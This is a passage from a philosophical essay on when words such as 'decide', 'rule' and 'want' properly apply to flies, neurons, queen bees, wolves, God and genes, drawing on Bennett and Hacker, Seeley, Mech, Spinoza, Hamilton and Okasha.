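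Alston's idea of a role helps distinguish the fly from the bucket. The fly's running total is connected to other states of the fly. It carries information about an odour the fly has learned to avoid, and the outcome is a movement that usually takes the fly away from that odour. The bucket has learned nothing and isn't avoiding anything. So there is a fairly good case that the fly decides, in a simple sense. People can also give reasons for a decision or regret it a week later, and anyone who thinks these are essential to deciding will say that the fly does something else. Figdor would probably answer, as she would about searching, that these are details of the human kind of deciding.

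### Whole animals and their parts

Figdor extends the argument from flies to single neurons, using a model of learning from reward that biologists describe in terms of expectation and surprise. This conflicts with the view of Bennett and Hacker, who think most such words properly apply to the whole animal. In their *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (2006), they hold that it makes no sense to say that a brain, or any part of one, thinks, knows or wants something. They compare this to saying that an aeroplane's engines fly, when the engines are only what the aeroplane needs in order to fly.

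Bennett and Hacker's more specific reason is that behaviour is part of what gives "thinks" its meaning. If a small girl sees the cat run under the sofa and toddles over to look for it, we can say that she thinks the cat is there, even though she is too young to explain herself. A piece of her brain can't toddle anywhere or look puzzled when there is no cat. In their view, nothing it could do would count as thinking that the cat is there, so the claim that it thinks this is meaningless rather than false.

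Glock (2020), in *Minds, Brains, and Capacities*, defends this conclusion but restates the argument. In his version, applying a mental word to a thing makes sense only if the thing could meet the word's criteria, which consist of human behaviour or behaviour like it. Brains and their parts can't behave in that way, so mental words don't make sense when applied to them. A creature needn't display its state every time, since people can hide their pain. Glock also thinks Bennett and Hacker misdescribe the mistake of ascribing mental states to brains when they call it a fallacy about parts and wholes. They accept that a hand can hurt, so they can't be relying on a general rule that mental words never apply to parts of animals.

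Figdor makes a similar point about parts and wholes for the opposite purpose. A planet and some of its parts both rotate, so no general rule prevents a whole and its parts from doing the same thing. But this doesn't show that deciding is like rotating rather than flying. Bennett and Hacker had also complained that talk of brains deciding, unlike the theory of electricity, had no quantitative laws behind it. Figdor replies that the mathematical models provide the sort of evidence they said would change their minds. Glock answers that scientists still disagree about how to interpret these models and how well they predict. He doesn't object to a neuroscientist giving "prefers" a technical sense, provided that she explains it and doesn't go back to using the ordinary one.

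None of this counts against using mental words for the flies, which are whole animals and visibly turn towards one odour or the other. It is a bigger problem for Alston, because if using a mental word requires behaviour that would count as evidence for it, a believer has to say what God's behaviour looks like. Alston answers that God changes the world by acts of will, but "will" is one of the words whose use he is trying to justify.

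One can also agree with Bennett and Hacker that neurons don't decide without calling the claim that they do meaningless. The 160 cells hold the running total, which is one part of deciding. But as far as anyone knows, they have no aversion to the odour, and the fly, not the cells, leaves. On this view, "the cells decide" is false because the cells lack most of what deciding involves, and "the cells add up the evidence on which the fly decides" is closer to what the experiments found. Further experiments could show that this verdict is wrong, whereas no result could count for or against a meaningless claim.

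### Words for roles and words for feelings

Alston and Figdor both rely on examples such as "know", "intend" and "decide", which may be unusually favourable to their arguments. Bennett and Hacker point out that we don't tell thoughts apart by how they feel. In reply to Searle's claim that there is something it is like to think that 2 + 2 = 4, they ask what it is like and how it differs from thinking that 3 + 3 = 6. Sensations do differ in how they feel, since a pain can burn or throb, and it can get better or worse.

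We can test whether a word for a mental state depends on feeling by taking the feeling away and asking whether the word still applies. A woman who intends to visit her sister in June still intends to while she is asleep or absorbed in her work and feels nothing about the visit. Her intention consists largely in what she will do and plan, and in what would make her change her mind. But if we say that a man is suffering and feels nothing, we seem to contradict ourselves, even if we add that he cries out, avoids whatever injured him and asks for a doctor.

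Some functionalists would disagree. They think pain, too, is just a state with a certain role, so anything with a state in that role is in pain. Alston avoids this dispute by claiming only that a role is part of what each word means. That is enough for "intends" to be literally true of a very different mind, since the role may be nearly all the word means. But if feeling is essential to suffering, a being could have a state that plays the whole role of suffering and still not suffer, so his claim is not enough to show that "suffers" is literally true of it.

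Love is harder to classify. Aquinas thought that God literally loves and rejoices, though without the bodily side of these emotions, but that sorrow and anger apply to him only metaphorically because they imply that something is wrong with him. Alston wants to account for "love" too, but the common core he works out covers only knowing things and recognising what is good. A God who recognises that a person's welfare is good and brings it about does part of what someone who loves that person would do, but so does a conscientious trustee who can't stand the young man whose money she manages. Some of what the trustee lacks may also be a matter of functional role, such as a commitment to this person that wouldn't transfer to someone equally deserving. But many believers who say that God loves them presumably also mean that he feels something for them.

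Figdor warns against treating feelings as decisive. People once knew water only by how it looked and behaved, and later discovered what it was. She thinks our concepts of mental states could change in the same way, as we use models to find similarities that introspection can't reveal. This is plausible for deciding, since people are often wrong about how they reached a decision, but less plausible for pain. Saul Kripke argued in lectures in 1970 that a state that feels exactly like pain is pain, whereas something can look and taste like water without being water.

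The flies had learned to avoid one concentration of the odour because something bad came with it. We can't conclude that they dreaded it, although it would be natural to say so, because the threshold, the rate of evidence and the time for sensing and moving could all have the same values in a fly that dreaded the odour and in one that felt nothing.

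## Lords, kings and queens as models of control

People use human words to describe how one agent controls others, for example when they say the queen rules the hive, the alpha wolf commands the pack, or God is Lord of the world. Someone who calls a thing a ruler usually asserts five things: the group has one centre, commands come from that centre, it knows the state of the whole group, it has a will and could have chosen otherwise, and the others obey it.

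All five assertions come from an idea of what a human king is like. A group can fit that idea in some respects and not in others, so each assertion needs its own test.

| What calling something a ruler asserts | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| There is one centre | Different members settle different matters |
| Commands flow outward from the centre | The centre sends out nothing that tells the others what to do |
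| The centre knows the state of the whole | It lacks the information on which the group's choices depend |
| The centre could have chosen otherwise | Its own nature fixes everything it does |
| The others obey | They do the same things without orders, or ignore orders at no cost |

### The king bee and his successor

Most Greek and Roman writers on bees thought a king ruled the hive. *The Perfect King Bee* (Van Overmeire, 2011) compares ten of them. Xenophon's leader of the bees does no work but supervises the others, and chooses a founder when the hive needs a new colony. Varro's kings give commands with a voice like a trumpet. Pliny gives the king guards, lictors (Roman attendants), and a spot on his head that looks like a diadem. Several writers add that the bees obey their king willingly and that their society collapses without him. Aristotle, by contrast, thought a hive needed more than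 one king to survive, but that too many would split it into factions.

These writers had watched bees, or talked to people who had, and a hive does contain one unusually large bee that the colony can't survive long without. But they interpreted the hive using ideas about good government, and some then used the bees to teach those ideas. Seneca told the young emperor Nero that nature had given the king bee no sting, so a great ruler should not be cruel either. This reasoning is circular, because if people describe the hive as a monarchy because they already think monarchy is natural, the hive gives them no further evidence that it is.

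Beekeepers eventually realised that the large bee was female. The Public Domain Review's *Charles Butler's The Feminine Monarchie* credits the Spaniard Luis Méndez de Torres, who in 1586 called her the mistress of the swarm. Charles Butler, a Hampshire priest and beekeeper, told English readers in 1609 that she was female, but he still thought she ruled. The Folger Shakespeare Library's *The political insect* quotes his claim that the bees love, revere and obey their queen in all things, and that God had used the hive to show people "an expresse patterne of a perfect monarchie".

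Later in the seventeenth century the Dutch naturalist Jan Swammerdam dissected bees under a microscope. According to Leiden Science Magazine's *The bees' society*, he saw the queen's ovaries and still kept calling her a king. Butler and Swammerdam had corrected a mistake about her sex, but the assumption that she ruled was a separate mistake, because having ovaries is no evidence that other bees obey her. That assumption is still common. St John's College, Cambridge's *The feminine monarchy, or, the history of bees* (2018), a note about the library's copy of Butler, describes the discovery that a queen "presided over" the colony instead of a male ruler.

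### What the queen does

The queen's main work is laying eggs. In early summer she can lay more than 1,000 a day, and she is normally the mother of almost every bee in the hive. Her pheromones attract attendants, who feed and groom her and spread the chemicals through the colony. While these pheromones are present, most workers' ovaries stay undeveloped and the workers are less inclined to raise new queens. If she disappears, the workers notice within hours and soon start giving some young larvae the diet that turns a female into a queen.

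A queen bee's pheromones mainly signal to the workers that a fertile queen is present. Calling them commands seems natural because they come from one bee and change what thousands of others do. But unlike a king, who can order his army to march one day and stay at home the next, the queen can't use her pheromones to tell the workers to fetch nectar from the orchard or move to a different tree.

The biologists Laurent Keller and Peter Nonacs argued in 1993 that queen pheromones are better understood as signals than as a means of control. In their view, workers respond because doing so usually helps them pass on their own genes, so the queen doesn't have to force them. The workers also control much of what the queen does. They build the cells, and she lays fertilised eggs, which become females, in the small ones and unfertilised eggs, which become males, in the larger ones. Before a swarm leaves,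 the workers feed her less, which makes her light enough to fly.

### How a swarm chooses a home

A crowded honeybee colony often divides in late spring or early summer. The old queen leaves with perhaps 10,000 workers, and they hang from a branch in a cluster while a few hundred scouts look for a new home. The scouts choose the home, even though a poor choice can kill the colony and we might expect a ruling queen to make it.

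The biologist Thomas Seeley describes what happens instead in *Honeybee Democracy* (2010), building on Martin Lindauer's observations in the 1950s. A scout that finds a suitable hole in a tree inspects it, flies back and performs a waggle dance on the surface of the cluster. The dance indicates the site's direction and distance, and other scouts go to inspect it. The better the site, the more circuits of the dance the scout performs. She then returns to the site repeatedly, dancing about 15 fewer circuits after each visit until she stops.

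This decline makes differences between sites larger. Suppose one scout starts with 90 circuits for a good site and another starts with 30 for a mediocre one. The first performs 90 + 75 + 60 + 45 + 30 + 15 = 315 circuits in total, and the second performs 30 + 15 = 45. The good site gets three times as much dancing at first and seven times as much overall. It therefore attracts more scouts, which dance for it in turn. Support for the mediocre site fades without any bee having to compare the two.

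Seeley and his colleague Kirk Visscher wanted to know how the bees tell when they have finished choosing a nest site. In a study published in 2003, they watched four swarms choose between two nest boxes. Once 10 to 15 or more bees had gathered at one of the boxes, the scouts began making a piping sound, which prompts the other bees to warm up their flight muscles. The scouts didn't wait until all the dancers agreed, so they seemed to respond to a quorum at the site rather than a consensus in the cluster.

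Seeley and Visscher then tested this by putting five good boxes close together, which spread the scouts out so that a quorum at any one box took longer to form. The piping and the departure came much later, as they had predicted. In another experiment, on an island off Maine, Seeley and Susannah Buhrman offered each of five swarms one box of 40 litres, a good size for a colony, and four boxes of only 15 litres. Four of the swarms chose the large box. If the swarms had chosen at random, the chance of at least four choosing the large box would have been less than 1%.

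The queen doesn't choose where the swarm goes, and she takes no part in the search or the dancing. Researchers often confine her to a small cage inside the cluster, and the scouts still find a site and agree on it. But the swarm needs her, since it can't survive without her eggs. If it flies off and she can't follow, it turns back.

No other bee rules the swarm in the queen's place. Most scouts visit only one site, so none of them knows how all the options compare, and none can order the rest to leave. Seeley's word "democracy" fits much better than "monarchy", but it also comes from human politics and has its own negative analogy. Voters often want different things and have to accept the result, whereas the scouts in a swarm all need the same good home. A scout whose site loses stops dancing for it.

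### The alpha wolf

Zoologists who studied captive wolves made a different mistake, because the struggles for rank they described were real. *Expression Studies on Wolves* (Schenkel, 1947) reports on two successive packs at the Basel zoo, where up to ten wolves lived in an enclosure of about 10 by 20 metres. Every winter, violent rivalries between wolves of the same sex ended in two orders of rank, one for each sex. The top male and top female formed a pair and defended their positions by "incessant control and repression" of their rivals. High-ranking wolves sometimes attacked the weakest, and repeated attacks could be fatal.

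Even among these wolves, high rank differed from kingship. Schenkel calls the rank order an unstable equilibrium that a change in the pack or its living conditions could upset. The whole pack took part in quarrels about status, and high rank mattered mainly because it gave a wolf the opportunity to mate.

The biologist L. David Mech helped to spread the idea of the alpha wolf in his 1970 book *The Wolf*, and later did much to correct it. Each summer from 1986 to 1998, he watched a wild pack on Ellesmere Island in the Canadian Arctic. The wolves became so used to him that he could sometimes observe them from a metre away, and he never saw a contest for dominance. In *Alpha status, dominance, and division of labor in wolf packs* (1999), Mech combines these observations with a review of other field studies and concludes that a typical pack is a family, made up of a breeding pair and their young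 from the previous one to three years.

The wolves did have ranks. In 1988 Mech recorded 30 acts of submission, such as crouching and licking another wolf's mouth, 28 of them towards a parent. In three summers when no older offspring or other adults were present, he counted 34 such acts between the parents, all by the female towards the male. The father could also behave like a greedy king. In June 1991 an old female brought a dried-up hare to the den and took it to him instead of to the pups. He snatched it, ignored her begging and his mate's, and chewed it for 20 to 30 minutes.

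But a wolf can rank above others without ruling them. The mother led mainly in caring for the pups and defending them, and the father mainly in foraging. Even a low-ranking wolf would defend food in its mouth against any challenger, including a parent. Mech thinks calling a wolf parent "alpha" usually adds nothing, as with calling a human mother the alpha of her children. Anyone who knows that the wolves are parents and young offspring can already guess who will defer to whom.

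### How the zoo produced the error

Captive packs differed from wild ones in which wolves they contained and whether those wolves could leave. Zoos usually put together wolves from various places, so a pack could contain several unrelated adults of the same sex. In the wild, most young wolves leave their parents at one or two years old and try to find a mate elsewhere. The youngest wild wolves known to have bred were 22 months old, so a son has usually left home by the time he could compete with his father. In an enclosure, he and every other adult that wants to breed have to stay.

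A zoologist in Basel could therefore describe every fight correctly and still be wrong about wolves in general. Watching the same enclosure for another ten years wouldn't have helped, because its wolves were unrepresentative. Mech compares this approach to drawing conclusions about human families from studying people in refugee camps.

Schenkel recognised part of the problem. He wrote that captivity kept the wolves from having a normal social life, and that nobody had thoroughly studied the social life of wild wolves. For a rough picture of wild packs, he referred readers to animal stories by Jack London and other novelists. In a footnote, he also reported that a pack might be a pair of wolves with their yearling or two-year-old offspring.

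Mech's 1999 paper cites his own 1970 book both among works that present the alpha pair as holding rivals in check and among works that describe the pack as usually a family. Like Butler, Mech had found out who the animals were but kept the assumption about how they were governed.

Mech's evidence from Ellesmere Island comes mostly from one pack, he recorded few acts of submission, and he was there in summer, whereas Schenkel saw the worst rivalries in winter. Mech replies that most wild packs contain only one breeding pair, which leaves little to fight over in any season. This is plausible, and the other field studies he cites support his description of the pack as a family.

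Dominance terms still describe captive groups of unrelated adults reasonably well, and they may describe the few wild packs in which more than one female breeds. In Scientific American's *Is the Alpha Wolf Idea a Myth?*, the biologist David Ausband thinks "alpha" is appropriate for packs with several breeders, because one dominant female is still "calling the shots". Perhaps 10% to 15% of packs in the northern Rocky Mountains had several breeders before legal hunting and trapping of wolves began there in 2009. Ausband has found only one such pack in Idaho since then. On his website, *Wolf news and information*, Mech explains that he prefers to call such a female a "dominant breeder", a term that still indicates her rank but doesn't suggest that she won it in a fight.

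### God as king

Baruch Spinoza thought that people misunderstood God by imagining him as a king. In a note in the second part of his *Ethics* (1677), he writes that most people take God's power to be a free will and a right over everything that exists, so that God could destroy the whole world if he chose. *The Power of God and the Power of Kings* (2023), a study of this note, points out that Spinoza had already distinguished God's power from that of kings several times. Spinoza adds that nobody will understand his philosophy without taking great care not to confuse the two.

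Spinoza objects most strongly to the idea that God could have chosen otherwise. He holds that God acts by the same necessity by which he understands himself, and that everything follows from God's nature as the sum of a triangle's angles follows from the nature of a triangle. Spinoza also identifies God with nature, so God does not send instructions to the world from outside it. Spinoza's unfinished *Political Treatise* argues that the law of nature forbids only what nobody wants and nobody can do. Obeying a tax law means paying when one could have refused, but nobody can refuse to follow a law of nature.

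Most Jews and Christians would reject Spinoza's premises, since they traditionally hold that God created the world freely and could have chosen not to. His warning is still useful to them, because the fact that kings act by choice is no reason to think that God does, though believers may have other good reasons to think so. James I of England reasoned in the opposite direction, from God to kings. He told Parliament in 1610 that kings are "justly called gods" because their power over their subjects resembles God's power to make or destroy at his pleasure. Someone who accepts both comparisons can use each to support the other, as Roman writers could with the king bee and the good emperor.

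Aquinas, who held that words such as "good" apply to God by analogy, discusses "Lord" separately in article 7 of the same question. He believed that God doesn't change, but God can't have been Lord of creatures before there were any, so becoming Lord seems to have changed him. Aquinas replies that "Lord" names a relation, and that a thing can acquire a relation without changing. A column can be first on an animal's right and then on its left, though only the animal has moved. In the same way, creatures really depend on God, while the corresponding relation in God exists only in our way of thinking about him. Aquinas still thinks that God really is Lord, because creatures really are subject to him.

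On this account, calling God "Lord" describes creatures as subject to him more than it describes how he governs them. The word alone doesn't establish that he governs by giving orders, though Aquinas had other reasons to believe in divine commands. The relation also differs from the one between a king and his people, because a man who becomes king acquires an income, an army, and reasons to fear the people who supply them.

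The theologian Sallie McFague was more concerned with how the image affects believers. In *Models of God* (1987) she argues that the monarchical model makes God distant from the world, connects him almost entirely with humans, and has him control everything by domination or benevolence. She thought this was dangerous in an age of nuclear weapons and environmental damage. People who imagine an all-powerful king may admire domination, or may rely on him to prevent a catastrophe. She proposed other models, including God as mother, lover and friend, and the world as God's body.

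Richard Bauckham's *The Theology of the Book of Revelation* (1993) answers this kind of criticism. Revelation, written for Christians under the Roman Empire, puts God on a throne to deny that the emperor deserved worship. If only God has absolute authority, no human ruler can claim it. Gideon uses the image the same way in the Book of Judges, where he refuses to become a ruler because God rules Israel.

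Gideon and James I drew opposite conclusions about human power from similar language about God, so the image of God as king doesn't have one fixed political effect. McFague could still be right about its usual effect, but that is a question for historians and psychologists, and her case is mainly theological. Their findings wouldn't settle whether God resembles a king, because whether an image makes people passive or responsible doesn't show whether it is accurate.

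### What kings can do

Spinoza denies that a king controls his kingdom, though people who argue about whether God or a queen bee is like a king often assume that he does. In chapter 6 of the *Political Treatise*, he argues that nobody has more right than he has power, and that one man has far too little power to govern a commonwealth. A king therefore looks for commanders, counsellors and friends, and entrusts them with his own safety and everyone else's. A so-called absolute monarchy is in practice a hidden aristocracy, which Spinoza considers the worst kind. If the king is a child, ill or very old, he reigns only as long as the people around him allow it.

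More formal authority can make the king's position worse. He has to fear his own citizens, especially the wise and the rich, and any son who is able and popular. So he brings up his sons to be harmless, and his courtiers gladly help because they want a successor they can manipulate. Spinoza concludes that the more completely a people transfers its right to a king, the less the king is under his own control.

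He considers an apparent counterexample, the Ottoman Empire, which had lasted longer without notable change than any democracy. He answers that slavery is not the same as peace. He could also have answered that a state may last a long time even if its ruler controls little of what happens in it.

A king also can't know the state of the whole by himself. *Of Monarchy (Continuation)*, the seventh chapter, points out that one person can't examine everything, and is sometimes tired, ill or busy. Spinoza therefore imagines a state of up to 600 clans, which together supply a large council that the king formally depends on. The council handles every petition and letter to the king, and Spinoza compares the king to a mind and the council to its senses. On important matters each clan has one vote, and an opinion with fewer than 100 votes goes no further. At most six opinions can therefore reach the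 king, and he must choose one of them.

Obeying someone can mean refusing their later orders. Ulysses ordered his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could safely hear the Sirens. When he then ordered them to let him go, they obeyed his first order by refusing. Spinoza thinks ministers likewise obey a king when they uphold his fundamental laws against his later orders.

The king in most comparisons is therefore idealised. Greek and Roman writers made this mistake with bees, since their king bee resembled the good ruler of philosophers' treatises much more than any actual emperor. Spinoza was writing about constitutions and doesn't suggest using real kings as models for anything else. But a real king may often be the better model, because he raises questions that the idealised one hides: who informs him, who carries out his orders, what happens if they refuse, and who could replace him.

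People often say that the brain rules the body. If they have a perfect king in mind, they will expect every movement to begin with an order from the brain. A real king, who leaves some matters to local officials, is closer to the truth, since the spinal cord starts to pull a hand away from a hot stove before the brain has had time to respond. A real king is also a slightly better model for the queen bee, because her attendants feed her and her workers can replace her if her egg-laying fails. He is still not a good one, because even Spinoza's king chooses between the opinions he receives, while the queen is not offered a choice of nest sites.

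Real kings have ranged from conquerors to prisoners in their own palaces, so someone who says only that an agent is like a real king has predicted very little. They also need to specify what the agent depends on and for what. For traditional theology, the real king may be the worse model, since most theologians hold that God needs no ministers or reports.

### Taking away the centre

Calling part of a system its ruler is valid when removing or changing that part affects the system as removing or changing a commander would. A large effect isn't enough, since an animal dies if it loses its heart, but the heart doesn't command the other organs. If a group depends on commands, matters that need new orders should stall soon after the ruler disappears, while routine work carries on. A new ruler with different aims should be able to redirect the same subjects quickly. Cutting off the ruler's messages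 should have much the same effect as removing the ruler.

The ancient writers were right that a hive without its queen is in serious trouble. But a colony that loses its queen usually continues to forage, and the workers start raising a replacement. If they fail, the colony dwindles over the following weeks and months as the old workers die without being replaced. We should expect this pattern if the queen is the colony's only mother rather than its ruler.

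A beekeeper with a bad-tempered colony can replace its queen with one from a gentle strain, and the colony generally becomes gentler. But most of the change takes a month or two, about as long as it takes the new queen's daughters to replace the existing workers. According to Van Overmeire, Virgil thought that bees resemble their king, just as a people follows the example of a good monarch. Workers do resemble their queen, but through inheritance rather than by following her example.

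If a wolf pack were a hierarchy of rivals, the second-ranked male should take over when the top male dies. In a family, the next males in line are usually the widow's own sons. Mech cites cases in which a wolf from outside the pack took the dead parent's place, which is easier to explain if the surviving parent needed a new mate.

Some human rulers do better on this test than Spinoza's argument might suggest. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied 57 national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, so the timing had little to do with the state of the economy. Economic growth changed after these deaths by more than chance would explain. The effect was strongest for autocrats, particularly those with few constraints on their power, and the study found none for democratic leaders. So who rules can matter a great deal, even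 if the ruler depends on many other people. But a leader can also change growth without intending to, by starting a war he expected to win or by frightening investors, so the result doesn't show that autocrats could steer the economy as they wished.

Nobody can remove God and see what happens. Aquinas and Spinoza both thought that nothing would continue to exist without God's power. If they were right, the world depends on God far more than a kingdom depends on its king, since kingdoms usually outlast their kings. But this is a claim about what keeps things in existence, and it doesn't settle whether anything in the world happens because God commanded it.

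## The perfectly rational agent as a model of genes and organisms

Economists often build models in which people and firms always choose the best option open to them. This is an idealisation, and economists know that real people make mistakes. Milton Friedman defended such models in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) with the example of an expert billiard player. He thought we could predict the player's shots very well by supposing that the player acts "as if he knew the complicated mathematical formulas" for the best angles. Friedman didn't believe that players do these calculations. He trusted the prediction because a player who couldn't somehow reach much the same results wouldn't be an expert.

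Friedman reasoned about firms in the same way. A manager may never have calculated a marginal cost, but a firm that keeps setting its output badly will lose money and eventually close. The firms that survive should therefore behave roughly as if they were maximising profit.

A contributor to Evonomics objects that the argument is circular and that we learn nothing about billiard players from it. But we usually identify experts by the games they have won, so it is a real prediction that they will also play well tomorrow. The argument would be circular if "expert" meant someone who plays the shots a physicist would recommend. The objection is stronger when conditions change. Suppose we tilt the table by two degrees and tell the player. Someone who solved equations could allow for the slope on his first shot, but a real expert would probably miss several times before he adjusted. Practice has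 made him play as if he solved equations, but only on the kind of table he practised on. To predict his misses, we have to know something about how he actually plays.

### What "the gene wants copies" adds

Natural selection removes organisms that reproduce badly, much as competition removes badly run firms. Biologists can therefore often describe an animal as if it were trying to leave as many offspring as possible, or a gene as if it wanted as many copies of itself as possible. The description of the gene helps explain why some animals help their relatives even when this reduces their own reproduction.

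In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours such help. Suppose a rare gene makes an animal help its sibling. As a result, the helper has C fewer offspring and the sibling has B more. Each offspring that the helper loses would have had a 1/2 chance of inheriting the gene, so the gene loses C/2 copies on average. The sibling carries the same gene with probability r, the relatedness of the two animals, and a sibling that carries it passes it on to half of its additional offspring. The gene therefore gains r × B/2 copies on average. It gains more than it loses when:

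r × B > C

This is Hamilton's rule. For full siblings, r is 1/2. If helping leaves the helper with 2 fewer offspring and the sibling with 5 more, a gene for helping loses 1 copy on average and gains 1.25, so it spreads. For half-siblings, r is 1/4 and the same help gains only about 0.63 copies, so a gene for giving it would die out.

The rule also works for common genes. Suppose 40% of animals have the gene, and each animal has only one version of it. A carrier's full sibling then has the gene with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, and a non-carrier's with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Carriers are therefore more likely to have a helpful sibling, and the difference in probability, 0.5, is again r. It would be the same if 5% or 95% of animals had the gene.

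This calculation doesn't require the gene to want anything, but the phrase can help a biologist decide what to calculate. Gardner (2019) points out that logical problems that stump most people become easy when they are about agents with goals. He thinks biologists, too, are more likely to notice patterns when they think of organisms as agents than when they think only about changing gene frequencies.

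For example, worker honeybees eat eggs that other workers have laid. Samir Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, says we could explain this by saying that the workers want the colony to raise the queen's offspring instead. Someone who asks why a worker's genes would "want" this will compare how likely those genes are to have copies in each kind of egg. Workers' eggs are unfertilised and become males, so we can compare them with the queen's sons. A given gene in a worker has a 1/4 chance of having a copy in her brother, 3/8 in the son of a full sister and 1/8 in the son of a half-sister. Honeybee queens typically mate with ten or more males, so most workers in a hive are half-sisters. With ten equally successful fathers, the average chance for another worker's son is 0.15, well below the 0.25 for a brother. A worker's genes therefore tend to leave more copies if she eats the other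 worker's egg. The same comparison predicts that workers will have less reason to eat each other's eggs in species whose queens mate only once, because the sons of full sisters are closer relatives than brothers.

Okasha stresses that this kind of explanation is about why a behaviour evolved, and that the bee "does not really want anything". Someone who treats it as an account of what the animal wants will make wrong predictions in unusual conditions, like someone who expects the billiard player to allow for the tilted table. Okasha discusses freshwater plankton that move up and down each day. They respond mainly to light, but the behaviour probably evolved because of something that goes with light, such as danger from predators. An agent that wanted to avoid predators and knew there were none in its tank would have no reason to move away from a lamp, but real plankton respond to the lamp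 anyway.

### Organisms whose parts share a purpose

Okasha's book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) examines when biologists are justified in treating an organism as an agent. His main condition is that the organism has unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to one overall goal, usually its own reproductive success. Finding food, keeping warm and attracting a mate all contribute to this goal. Okasha compares an organism without such unity to a person whose aims conflict so badly that we can't say what she is trying to achieve.

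This condition makes "the animal wants offspring" a stronger claim than "the animal's traits have functions". A biologist can identify the function of each trait separately, even if some traits work against others. But if she describes the whole animal as pursuing a goal, she implies that the functions fit together. They usually do, but they might not have, so Okasha concludes that the description is "not idle metaphor".

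The assumption that an organism's traits serve its own reproduction is partly false for some males of the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*. Normally, half of a male's sperm carry his X chromosome and produce daughters, and half carry his Y chromosome and produce sons. But some males have an X chromosome with genes that kill the Y-bearing sperm. These males produce far fewer viable sperm, all of which carry the X. Suppose the genes reduce a male's offspring from 10 to 8. All 8 carry his X chromosome, instead of the usual 5. The chromosome benefits as long as he has more than half the normal number of offspring. A biologist who assumed that all of the fly's traits served its reproduction would search without success for a way that killing its own sperm helped the fly.

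Parasites can also destroy unity of purpose. When a certain liver fluke infects an ant, the ant climbs to the top of a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself there with its jaws. This makes a sheep more likely to eat it, and the fluke has to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. We can still predict the ant's foraging by treating the ant as an agent, because foraging helps the ant survive. To make sense of the climb, we have to treat the fluke as an agent too.

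Most organisms have evolved ways to suppress conflicts among their genes. For instance, when an animal makes sperm or eggs, its two versions of a gene usually have an equal chance of ending up in each one. Most genes can then spread only by helping the whole animal reproduce, so it makes sense to describe reproduction as the animal's goal. A reviewer of Okasha's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that organisms are the main examples of biological agents because they have unity of purpose more readily than genes or groups do. Some groups may still come close. Honeybee workers eat each other's eggs, which removes one source of conflict in the hive and makes a colony more like a single agent than a herd of cattle is.

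### Why selection doesn't pursue the good of the population

People sometimes talk as if natural selection were an agent that wanted species to flourish. We can test this idea with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose animals meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. If a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing.

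If 90% of the animals cooperate, cooperators get 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 on average, and defectors get 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. The average for the whole population is 0.9 × 2.7 + 0.1 × 4.6 = 2.89. Suppose also that animals have offspring in proportion to their payoffs, and that the offspring behave like their parents. Defectors then increase from 10% to about 16% in one generation, and they keep spreading:

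| Generation | Cooperators | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.89 |
| 2 | 75% | 2.69 |
| 4 | 48% | 2.21 |
| 6 | 16% | 1.45 |
| 8 | 0.7% | 1.02 |

The average payoff falls towards 1, although every animal would get 3 if they all cooperated. An agent that cared about the population would stop the defectors from spreading. Selection can't do this, because it consists only of some animals leaving more offspring than others.

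Selection doesn't always favour defectors either. Suppose each animal has a 1/2 chance of meeting its own type and otherwise meets a random member of the population. This is the case for full siblings in the simple model where each animal carries one version of the gene. With 90% cooperators, cooperators now get 2.85 on average and defectors get 2.80, so cooperation spreads.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith thinks that describing evolution in terms of agents encourages people to suspect hidden schemers behind its results, a habit he called "Darwinian Paranoia" in a 2009 book. *Agential thinking* reports Daniel Dennett's response that Godfrey-Smith didn't support the charge with illuminating examples or an extended argument. The paper itself accepts that the dangers of this way of thinking have had too little attention.

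Okasha's defence of agent language answers part of this worry. He argues that a biologist needs evidence that an organism's traits serve one goal before she treats it as an agent. Similarly, if she says that the fly's X chromosome cheats, she should be able to show that it gets into more than its share of offspring at the fly's expense. But a reader may still imagine that the chromosome has a plan. If nothing stopped it from spreading, the population could eventually have too few males to survive, and the chromosome would disappear with it. A reader who took the plan literally would expect the chromosome to hold back to protect its copies. That prediction would be wrong, because the chromosome can't foresee the danger.

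### The cost of perfectly consistent beliefs

When we take the intentional stance towards a person, we usually start by assuming that she is perfectly rational, which includes having consistent beliefs. In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* (1988), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak calculated how much work it would take to check whether her beliefs are consistent.

We can use a truth table to check whether beliefs are consistent. We list every combination of true and false for the basic statements that the beliefs are about, and look for a row in which all the beliefs are true. Each additional independent statement doubles the number of rows, so three statements require 8 rows and 20 require about a million.

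Cherniak imagined a computer that checks each row of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton, or about 3 × 10^23 rows per second. In 20 billion years, which he took as the age of the universe, it could check fewer than 2 × 10^41 rows. That is enough for a table of 137 statements but not for one of 138, which has more than 3 × 10^41 rows. Using today's estimate of about 13.8 billion years lowers the limit by only one statement. By Cherniak's rough estimate, an adult knows about 100,000 general facts and remembers over two million particular events.

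Truth tables are an especially slow method, and people and computers often find contradictions without listing every case. But nobody has found a method that is fast in all cases. Computer scientists call this problem satisfiability, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives a practical example: checking whether the requirements for a conference schedule are consistent. Reasoning with words such as "all" and "some" is harder. Cherniak points out that, by a theorem Alonzo Church proved in the 1930s, no algorithm can always determine whether a conclusion of this kind follows from its premises. A perfect logician would therefore have to do something that no computer could do, however fast.

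A real thinker can save effort by dividing her beliefs into groups. Checking ten separate groups of 20 statements takes about 10 million truth-table rows, while checking all 200 statements together takes more than 10^60. But she will miss contradictions between groups. Cherniak argued in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory* (1983) that we can't properly understand whether someone's actions are rational without a theory of how her memory is organised, including how it divides up her beliefs.

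For example, a woman may know that her sister is abroad until Friday and still plan to visit her at home on Thursday, because she hasn't connected the two. She would mention the trip at once if we asked where her sister was. But if we assume that her beliefs are perfectly consistent, we will wrongly conclude that she has forgotten about the trip or never knew about it.

### How an inferior option can change a choice

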